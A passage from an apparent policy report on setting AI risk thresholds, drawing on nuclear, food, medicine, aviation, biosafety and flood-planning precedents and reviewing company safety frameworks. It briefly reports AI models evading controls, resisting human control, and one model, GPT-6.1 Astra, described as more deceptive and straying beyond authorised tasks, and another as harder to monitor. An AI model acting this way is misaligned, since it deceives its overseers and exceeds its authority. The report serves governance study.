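The gap does not show that the estimates are right. They are opinions about an event with no precedent, and the two groups disagreed by a factor of eight. The forecasters were also judging the whole future of AI, including systems that nobody has built yet, so their figures do not measure the risk of releasing any particular model.

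Comparing the estimates with Britain's limit on individual risk gives a less dramatic result, but it requires no extrapolation because extinction would kill everyone. The AI experts' figure of one in 2,600 a year is above the unacceptable level of one in 10,000. The superforecasters' figure falls in the middle band, where a risk is tolerable if nobody can reasonably reduce it further. This comparison ignores the loss of society as a whole, so it understates the problem.

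### Four industries and AI

Behrens and Özcan wrote *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* for the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG), a European think tank. They compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, which they chose because these industries can harm the public and have well-developed rules.

| Industry | What regulators set | What companies must show |
|---|---|---|
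| Nuclear power | Numerical targets in the US and France, mainly ALARP in Britain | An up-to-date analysis of the plant's safety |
| Food | Limits on pesticide residues and other chemicals | That they control hazards at critical points in production |
| Medicines | Rules for trials and manufacturing | That the benefits to patients outweigh the risks |
| Aviation | Very low limits on the chance of critical failures | Safety evidence before approval and reports during service |

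In all four, public authorities decide what is acceptable, and companies must prove they meet the standard. All companies of the same type in a country follow the same rules, and inspectors keep checking them. In late 2024, when Behrens and Özcan wrote, AI developers were setting their own limits, and government institutes could test a model only if its developer agreed. Developers could therefore respond differently to the same danger. If a model could help a science student make a pathogen, Anthropic's policy was to stop developing it, while OpenAI's allowed development to continue.

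The comparison is a good argument against letting developers set their own limits, but a weaker one for strict numerical thresholds. Behrens and Özcan describe the American core-damage figure as a limit operators must demonstrate they meet, but the NRC's own history shows that it was a benchmark. British nuclear regulation relies more on case-by-case judgement, and medicines regulators weigh benefits against risks for each drug. These industries also have failure records or clinical trials to draw on, and there is no equivalent evidence for an AI catastrophe.

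### Using a risk limit to set a capability limit

AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger predefined safeguards regardless of the estimated risk. Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds, but the same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on who has access to the model and how well others can defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safeguards are hard to justify when a threshold has no clear connection to a particular harm.

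Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then use that limit to set its capability thresholds, and base its decisions mainly on those thresholds. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk limit, and they would give the limit a more direct role in decisions if risk estimates became more reliable.

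Suppose a regulator accepts a one-in-10,000 yearly chance that a model enables an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Analysts expect 20 groups a year to seek the model's help with such an attack, and they expect the safeguards to stop 99 attempts in 100, so an average of 0.2 groups a year would get through. The risk stays within the regulator's limit only if each of those groups has at most a one-in-2,000 chance of succeeding because of the model. Experts decide which test result would suggest that this chance had reached one in 2,000, and that result becomes the capability threshold.

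The calculation also shows when the threshold should change. If a new trick lets one attempt in ten through, the acceptable chance of success falls to one in 20,000, and the company should lower its capability threshold. The threshold is uncertain because the inputs are, but critics can at least dispute those inputs.

Some developers avoid setting an absolute limit by measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline might be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. French transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing one. This approach works if the baseline stays fixed. But if each of ten successive AI releases adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the final risk is 2.6 times the original, even though no single increase looked alarming.

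### Who should choose the number

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI developers and safety organisations have taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept. They cite Starr's view that in a democracy technologists should measure the risk and leave that decision to elected and accountable people. They also accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means using established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for much weaker practices. Their main concern is military AI, where they think talk of an arms race and of speculative extinction risks has become an excuse for lower standards.

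Khlaaf and Myers West make a strong point about authority, since no voter chose the limits in any company's safety framework. However, they make the nuclear precedent sound more settled and more democratic than it was. Experts still disagreed about nuclear limits in 1982, and unelected commissioners adopted the final goals, which began as a technical committee's proposal. Khlaaf and Myers West also follow Starr in associating a focus on societal risk with autocracies, but the term now means the chance of many deaths at once, and Britain, a democracy, limits it too.

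Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer think the danger is much greater and criticise the companies from the other direction. They wrote *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, though they speak only for themselves. They reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after its safeguards were in place, or how it would estimate that risk.

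Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance that they have overlooked or failed to detect a danger. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. A company could justify leaving out a danger by showing that its probability was very low, but not understanding the danger is a reason for more caution. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publishing a total because an honest total would make further development look reckless.

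A company that goes ahead implicitly judges the remaining risk acceptable. But a published estimate of that risk can be badly wrong, as the NASA managers' figure for the Space Shuttle was, and a total that includes unknown dangers would be even harder to check. The companies' frameworks have also changed since the review. OpenAI, for example, replaced its own in April 2025.

Others think numerical thresholds are premature while the estimates are so poor. The misuse calculation in the previous section gave a range too wide to show whether a model met a limit of one in 1,000. A company would be tempted to adjust its assumptions until the model passed. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would not yet base decisions mainly on risk thresholds. In 1981, the Atomic Industrial Forum similarly called it premature to use safety goals directly in licensing individual reactors.

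The NRC largely agreed with that argument but adopted goals anyway. It used them to judge whether its rules as a whole were strict enough, and kept licensing plants based on whether they followed those rules. A government could do the same for AI by stating how much risk it accepts and using that limit to decide how demanding its safeguards and tests should be. It would not have to claim it could measure each model against the limit. But a goal will have little effect if nobody can translate it into something inspectors can check, as the abandoned definition of a large release warns.

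### Benefits forgone and risks to other countries

A strict limit also deprives people of the benefits of whatever it prevents. *Risk Within Reason*, an article on how society manages risks to life, argues that people often give too much weight to the risks of acting compared with the risks of not acting. It says the same of how people treat frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate.

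Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would lead to a million deaths because new medical treatments arrived later. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. A cut of one in 800 billion would save an average of only 0.01 lives, which would not justify a million deaths. This is another reason not to use the extended British line as a rule. If future generations count, a much smaller cut than one in 8,000 would justify the delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing. A smaller cut would also be enough if the promised treatments are unlikely to arrive.

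Medicines regulators have an easier task because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. Starr recognised that this was not true of nuclear power and proposed compensating people who live near a plant, as part of its running costs. A catastrophic risk from AI puts everyone in the world in the position of those residents. Most of the profits go to a few companies and countries, and most of the people at risk have no vote where the decisions are made.

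A government that counted only its own citizens' deaths would set a very loose limit on global risks. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if the accepted frequency of a disaster falls in proportion to the deaths counted, Britain would accept a global catastrophe more than 100 times as often as a government that counted everyone. A strict national limit might not reduce the risk to Britain, because developers could move to a country with a looser one.

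Aviation offers a partial model. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards for its 193 member states, which apply them through their own regulators and can be stricter. Countries have a strong reason to cooperate because their airlines need to land abroad. AI companies can sell their services across borders without physically entering other countries, so governments would have to create a similar incentive, perhaps by letting only developers that meet a shared risk limit sell in their markets.

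## Deciding when no probability can be defended

For the worst AI dangers, estimates are too rough to show whether a model meets a risk limit. Governments have acted despite similar gaps in knowledge. They took precautions with animal feed, paused laboratory work on viruses while they studied it, and adopted plans for rising seas that they could change later. Defence and emergency planners also learned to prepare for many scenarios without first deciding which was most likely.

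### Precaution

Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established that the harm is real. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a basis of the European Union's environmental policy, and EU courts have since applied it to health. In guidance from 2000, the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, and that officials should weigh the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting and review each measure as evidence comes in.

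In December 1998 EU ministers banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk, and Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued. The court upheld the ban in 2002, ruling that the EU may not act on a purely hypothetical risk but need not wait for proof of harm.

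Denmark had banned the drug nearly a year before the EU. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues found that resistance in one species of bacteria from Danish chickens fell from 66% in 1997 to 34% in 2000. The country's wider withdrawal of growth promoters made more piglets ill, and vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat them, though total antibiotic use on farms still fell. Nobody has a good count of the human infections that the bans prevented.

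The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that inaction carries risks too, so a strict version of the principle would forbid every option. For example, Germany closed reactors early after the Fukushima accident and burned more coal and gas. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

The Commission's guidance partly answers Sunstein, since it requires officials to consider the consequences of doing nothing. But they then have to compare two uncertain harms, and the principle includes no method for doing so. The feed ban was a fairly easy case because farmers could raise animals without the drug and ministers could have reversed the ban. A ban on advanced AI would mean giving up much larger benefits, but an AI catastrophe might be irreversible.

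### Pausing research on dangerous viruses

Some biologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. This gain-of-function research might give early warning of a pandemic, but an altered virus could also escape and start one. Safety incidents at American government laboratories led to a pause in 2014, according to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015).

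In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). It allowed exceptions for urgent public health or security needs, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. An advisory board would compare the risks and benefits of the experiments with those of safer ways to learn the same things. Officials expected a new policy within a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017.

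The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract for the comparison, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Two of the firm's analysts, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* that the NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, which they couldn't supply because nobody had collected the data. The United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and apparently did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had.

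Most of the risk came from human error. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. The analysts found only one set of error rates from biological laboratories, so they took most of their figures from aerospace and nuclear power.

They therefore estimated how much each kind of experiment changed the risk compared with work on the unaltered virus. Many of the unknowns partly cancel out in this comparison, as they do in rough models of AI risk. The comparison helps a funder decide which experiments need the most scrutiny, but not whether to allow any of them. An experiment that raises the risk tenfold might raise it from one in a billion to one in 100 million, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Ritterson and Casagrande acknowledge that the lack of absolute numbers left the debate stuck on how much risk was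 acceptable.

They proposed a national database of accidents and near misses, and suggested that $5 million a year would pay for much of the missing research. The advisory board endorsed the database, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not address it. The pause gave the government three years to collect evidence, but the government did not fill the main gap in that time.

The rules have changed several times since. The 2017 guidance led to a special review for experiments that might create pandemic viruses, and a broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension. The NIH ended support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with weak oversight, and suspended support for the rest, according to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers.

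The U.S. Government issued its current rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. They prohibit federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent body must review any experiment that might fall into this category before an agency can fund it. The 2025 suspension stays in place until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the reviews, and their last deadline is in January 2027. The prohibition doesn't apply to laboratories that take no federal money.

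The new policy replaces lists of named pathogens with a judgement about each experiment. Reviewers have to decide whether a dangerous result has a "non-trivial likelihood" or is merely possible, which requires a rough probability even though they don't have to write it down. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the wording is too vague. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could prove too loose or too strict, as reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

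The objection to precaution applies here too. The American Society for Microbiology argued that shutting down gain-of-function research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported. The benefits are still disputed twelve years after the first pause. The GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, but found no broad agreement on what it had directly led to.

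### Plans that change as the sea rises

Robust decision-making starts from a plan instead of a forecast. In the version that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes published at RAND in 2003, analysts run a proposed plan through many simulated futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

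An adaptive plan also sets out later steps. Officials choose measurements to watch, called signposts, and a trigger value for each that starts the next step. Dutch flood planners work this way because nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. They list possible measures, estimate how much sea-level rise each can withstand, and avoid early choices that would rule out later ones. For example, contractors add sand to the coast every year and can add more if the sea rises faster.

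The trigger has to allow for the time the next step takes. Suppose a storm barrier works until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to build. If the sea rises by one centimetre a year, work must start when it has risen 30 centimetres. At two centimetres a year, work must start at 10 centimetres. Planners therefore need to track how fast the sea is rising as well as how far it has risen.

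In 2016 new research suggested that Antarctic ice could melt much faster than scientists had expected. The Dutch government responded in 2019 with a research programme to find out how long its existing strategy would last, without committing to new barriers. The Netherlands has had no sea flood like the one in 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people, but this is mostly due to older dikes and barriers. The adaptive plans have not yet been tested by the rapid sea level rise they are meant for. The Dutch also still use probabilities, setting a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of dike.

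AI leaves much less time between a signpost and the danger. Suppose a government wants new legal powers in place before AI agents can complete software projects that take a person a month (about 160 working hours), and that passing the law takes 18 months. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every three months, as METR's recent figures suggest, it will double six times before the law passes. The government would have to start when agents can complete tasks of two and a half hours, which is 160 hours divided by 64. Leading models passed that point before February 2026, so this government should already have started. Governments need to begin measures with long lead times before any clear warning. Signposts are better suited to measures that officials can take in days or weeks.

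### What the state must be able to do

Governments that use capability-based planning work out what they would need to be able to do across many possible emergencies, without estimating which is most likely. A team that can evacuate a city is useful after a flood, a chemical leak or an attack. American homeland security officials used this method in the 2000s to draw up a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios.

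Mengesha, Collins and colleagues adapted the method to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026). They noticed that 12 of the 15 American scenarios involved terrorism. To avoid a similar skew, they picked scenarios systematically from four classes: loss of control, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats and cyber attacks.

For each class, the team chose three axes with two values each. In the cyber class, the harm is intended or unintended, access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and the AI acts alone or with human approval. The axes give eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. When several fit, it chose the most severe. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the full matrix has 28.

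A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities and devised a way to rate each one in every scenario. Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, about whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate the capability's effectiveness from negligible to major and its side effects from low to severe, each on a three-point scale.

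The team kept the ratings separate instead of adding them into a total, so that a government could apply whichever decision rule suits its priorities. Each rule counts the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a test:

| Rule | Test |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
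| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It passes the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves and have so far covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. They present the results as an illustration of the method. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most rules. But mobilising institutions, which helps in most crises, seldom ends one by itself, and under the decisive-only rule it passed in just 4% of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use passed in 32%, the highest share under that rule.

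Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking holds up, governments could start preparing before they agree on how much risk to take. The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks, because four of the five count a capability as effective if it helps at least partly. The fifth rule sets a stricter test and gave a different ranking. Appointing a lead agency for each type of AI crisis is still a sensible first step, since it takes few resources and would be hard to do well during a crisis.

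According to the ratings, governments would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance rather than improvise them. The shortfall was larger for loss of control and concentrations of power than for biological and cyber threats, which existing institutions can partly address. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated indispensable. If the ratings are right, a government with half of the capabilities might be little better off than one with none.

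Britain already checks its capabilities in a similar way. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, describes a National Capabilities Assessment of 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the assessment's conclusions. The government calls the findings "systemic" and is acting on them, but it has not published them, so outsiders can't tell which capabilities fell short.

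The British assessment measures preparedness against the government's reasonable worst-case scenarios, so a good result would be little evidence of preparedness for loss of control unless one of those scenarios covers it. Mengesha and colleagues regard the assessment as the natural place for their method, but they found no body responsible for working out which capabilities AI would require. Their matrix also doesn't show when to invest in each capability, which the Dutch signposts would help decide.

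### Three rules for one decision

A government with a set of scenarios still needs a rule for choosing between options. In this invented example, it can let AI development carry on, require a licence for each new model, or pause development. The scores combine all benefits and harms on one scale, where higher is better.

| Option | Slow progress | Fast and safe | Serious misuse | Loss of control | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
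|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20 | 100 | 10 | −60 | **17.5** | −60 | 50 |
| Require licences | 15 | 60 | 20 | −40 | 13.75 | −40 | **40** |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 5 | −10 | −1.25 | **−10** | 100 |

Expected value weights each score by its probability. With no basis for probabilities, the government might treat the scenarios as equally likely and average the scores, which favours carrying on. If it instead compares only the worst score for each option, it will pause.

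Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available in the same scenario. If AI turns out to be fast and safe, a government that paused gets 0 when it could have had 100, so its regret is 100. A government that wants to minimise its maximum regret will choose licences, where the maximum is 40, lower than for any other option.

The three rules disagree here because the possible gains and losses are of similar size. If loss of control were 100 times as bad under every option, the pause would be best under all three. Under the original scores, if the other three scenarios share the remaining probability equally, carrying on has the highest expected value when the probability of loss of control is below about 37%, licences do from there to 50%, and a pause does above 50%. Officials who can't defend an exact probability may still be able to agree on whether it is above or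 below 37%.

A weakness of least regret is that its result can depend on an option the government would never choose. Suppose ministers rule out a pause before the analysis begins. In the loss-of-control scenario, carrying on is now compared with licences, so its largest regret drops to 20 and the least-regret choice switches from licences to carrying on. Analysts should therefore include every serious option, even an unpopular one.

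### Do the scenarios hide probabilities?

Critics can object that choosing scenarios implicitly assigns probabilities, and the table supports this objection. Suppose an analyst splits loss of control into two scenarios, one starting in a company and one in an army, each with the original scores. The average for carrying on falls to 2, and licences become the best choice with an average of 3. The ranking changes because the split raises the weight of loss of control from a quarter to two-fifths, even though the danger is the same.

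The same problem affects any method that counts scenarios, including the shares in the capability study. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out weights is not neutral, because the mix of scenarios in the collection then acts as the weighting. Their axes make this choice visible but don't remove it. Self-improving AI is one value of an axis in the loss-of-control class, so it appears in about half of the scenarios there, however likely it is. Preferring the more severe scenario for each combination also skews the collection towards disaster.

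Duplicating a scenario does not affect the worst-case and least-regret rules, because they depend only on extreme scores, but they are very sensitive to whether a scenario is included at all. Without the loss-of-control column, the worst-case choice changes from a pause to licences, and the least-regret choice from licences to carrying on. Someone has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include, which is a crude judgement about probability.

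The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't make the methods useless. Deciding that a scenario is worth considering takes much less knowledge than deciding that its probability is 3%. Analysts can also publish their scenarios and repeat the analysis after removing, merging or splitting some of them. If the preferred choice stays the same, officials can be more confident in it. If it depends on a single scenario, they know to look for better evidence about that scenario.

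### Whether to halt development

None of these methods can settle whether governments should halt the development of advanced AI, because the answer depends on facts the methods can't supply, such as whether other governments would join a halt and whether anyone could verify it. The example assumes that a pause mostly works, cutting the loss from −60 to −10. If developers moved to another country instead, loss of control might be equally bad under all three options. Carrying on would then have the best average and the smallest regret, however terrible the loss, because a pause would give up the benefits without preventing the disaster.

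The scores also depend on moral judgements, such as how much future generations count, so people who agree on all the facts could fill in the table differently.

Capability planning leaves the question open for a different reason. It mainly concerns how to respond once a crisis has begun. In one scenario that Mengesha and colleagues rated, a race to build artificial general intelligence, none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable to the response. They suggest this may be because their list has a gap or because an emergency response cannot solve the problem.

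A government that chooses a pause should decide beforehand what would end it. The American funding pause of 2014 was due to end, and did end, when officials adopted a new policy, whether or not anyone had measured the risk. For AI, the condition could be a specific result, such as a test showing that a developer can detect and stop a model that is evading its controls. Ministers would also need to set a date for deciding what to do if nobody has produced that result.

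## Matching safeguards to the hazard

Governments often regulate dangers whose probability they can't state. At laboratories and nuclear sites, they use two techniques for this. One is to sort hazards into tiers and require stronger safeguards in the higher ones. The other is to make designers prove that a plant can survive a fixed list of accidents, however unlikely. AI developers adopted tiers in 2023 but have used accident lists much less.

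### How laboratories and nuclear sites set tiers

Biosafety levels are sets of safeguards for containing the microbes a laboratory works with. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health define four levels in a joint manual, and each level adds to the safeguards of the one below.

| Level | Typical microbe | Hazard | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|---|
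| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Rarely makes healthy adults ill | Handwashing and basic good practice |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Illness that is usually treatable | Restricted access, cabinets for work that could create spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Serious disease that spreads through the air | Inward airflow, two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Often fatal, with few treatments | An isolated zone, air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

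The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A scientist first looks up the microbe's risk group, which reflects how badly it harms people and whether doctors can treat the infection, then considers what the experiment involves. HIV is in the second-highest risk group, but a hospital can test blood for it at level 2. A laboratory growing the virus in large, concentrated batches needs level 3. The scientist in charge proposes the level, and the institution's own biosafety committee reviews it. The manual is advisory, although funding conditions and separate rules for the most dangerous pathogens give much of it legal force.

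The US Department of Energy (DOE) sorts its nuclear facilities by the harm an accident could do if no safeguard worked. In Category 1 the harm could reach beyond the site, in Category 2 it could spread across the site, and in Category 3 it would stay close to the release. For most buildings, the sorting starts with the amount of each radioactive material inside. Under the DOE's 1992 standard, 8.4 grams of plutonium-239 put a building in Category 3 and 900 grams put it in Category 2. If a building holds several materials, their fractions of the threshold are added together. A building with half the Category 3 threshold for plutonium and 60% of the threshold for another material has a total of 1.1, which is enough for Category 3. The contractor that runs the site determines the category, and the DOE must approve the safety analysis based on it.

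Putting a hazard in the right containment tier does not guarantee safety. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in Surrey, which operated under Britain's strictest containment rules for animal diseases, and infected cattle nearby. Investigators thought the virus had probably leaked from old drains. The organisations on the site had discussed repairing the drains but had not done so.

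### A fixed list of accidents

For a water-cooled reactor, the classic design-basis accident is the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. The designer must assume that the site loses outside power at the same moment and show that the emergency cooling keeps the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204°C, but nobody has to calculate how often such a pipe breaks.

The single-failure rule makes the test harder. The designer must also assume that one safety component fails, whichever would do the most damage, and the plant must still pass. A plant that needs one diesel generator to run its pumps must therefore have at least two.

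Defence in depth means several separate layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safety advisers describe five layers. Good design and construction prevent faults, control systems correct the faults that still happen, and safety systems handle accidents the plant was designed to withstand. If those systems fail, operators try to limit damage to the core, and emergency services protect people outside. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactivity inside.

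These tests don't require calculating a probability, but someone still has to judge which accidents are believable enough to go on the list. The owner of the Fukushima plant originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and later raised its estimate to 5.7 metres. The wave in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

The single-failure rule also misses common-cause failures. The power station in the earlier example, with both generators in one basement, would pass, even though a flood would stop both. American regulators dealt with part of this problem in 1988, after probabilistic risk studies had shown how much a total loss of power could contribute to the danger. They added another pass-or-fail requirement, that plants be able to cope for a set time without any mains or generator power.

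### From biosafety levels to capability thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels modelled on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions within a year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 such policies and finds that they share the same basic parts. The policies pair capability thresholds with safeguards that mostly protect the trained model from theft or limit how people can use it.

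These pairings are called if-then commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete one as having two measurements. One tracks danger, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and the other tracks protection, such as the share of dangerous requests that the safeguards stop. If the first passes its threshold, the second must reach its own. The company should be able to explain why that second threshold is high enough, and should pause if it can't reach it.

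All three companies cover biological threats from people without expert training, so this hazard is useful for comparison. The table gives the main published wording in simplified form.

| | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, September 2025, amended April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm |
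| What follows | Protection against misuse and theft, explained in regular risk reports | Strong safeguards before release, and security during development | A reviewed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and stronger security |
| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |

The three thresholds are similar, but a model could cross one and not another. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, so its baseline doesn't rise each time someone releases a more dangerous model. Google considers the harm that would result, which is closer to actual risk but requires more guesswork about attackers. None of these thresholds is as simple as a quantity of plutonium.

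Anthropic has loosened its main commitment, which was to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Since version 3 of its policy, in February 2026, it has promised to delay development only if it thinks that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Though the promise is weaker, the same version requires regular public reports on risk, which let outsiders see more of Anthropic's reasoning.

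OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from its tracked dangers and let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyber attacks and weapons. Google tightened its policy in 2025 by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and covering models that might resist human control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), as amended in April, still identifies dangerous capability levels and attaches protocols to them.

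Regulators can have good technical reasons to relax a threshold. In the 2010s, new dose calculations led American nuclear officials to raise the plutonium threshold for Category 3 from 8.4 grams to 38.6 grams, which allowed a building at Los Alamos to hold more than four times as much without moving into a higher hazard category. Outsiders could examine the calculation. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing. They also found that several companies measured risk against their competitors, a baseline that can change over time.

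### Whether the tiers hold anyone back

The thresholds for biological weapons have led to safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that several developers added restrictions for the same reason. A cautious laboratory treats an unidentified microbe the same way. This approach matters for AI because tests seldom prove that a model lacks an ability.

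Some of the strictest decisions have been made outside the tiers. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The company said its scaling policy had not required this. Rep. Lieu said in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to two later Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

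OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

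This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence for capability thresholds, because the reported problem was the model's behaviour rather than a newly dangerous ability. OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed a new model by weeks.

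OpenAI's cyber ratings are a more direct test of the tiers. It rated both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest level, and the UK AI Security Institute said in December that its network tests supported the rating. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company will halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI released the first model in September and the second in November. The releases don't necessarily break the commitment, because OpenAI can end the halt by specifying the safeguards, but they show that a model can be released even with the highest rating.

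OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The institute ran its tests with the new safeguards off, so the results can't show whether those safeguards are good enough. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, which is another reason to doubt the safeguards. Some AI safeguards may get weaker as the model they contain gets stronger, whereas a sealed cabinet works as well for Ebola as it does for *Salmonella*.

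### A government hazard scale

Without a common scale, each company could keep defining its own tiers indefinitely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for all developers and a shared way to measure it, covering cyber attacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. The paper offers this as a method for comparing companies, not as a final set of thresholds.

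*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short American proposal that circulated in November, would give the job to the federal government. The text names no author, office or organisation, so readers can't tell who issued it or whether anyone with the power to enact it supports it. Senator Maria Cantwell had outlined a plan with a similar name in October, based on six principles according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The November text mentions neither Cantwell nor those principles, and a similar title is poor evidence of a shared author.

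The proposal argues that nuclear facilities have hazard categories with matching safeguards, but AI has no common measure of danger. As a result, companies write their own rules, and outside researchers usually get involved after something has gone wrong. The proposal contrasts this with weapons manufacturing, where the Pentagon places staff inside contractors' plants. It also says that legal protections written for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even though the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work.

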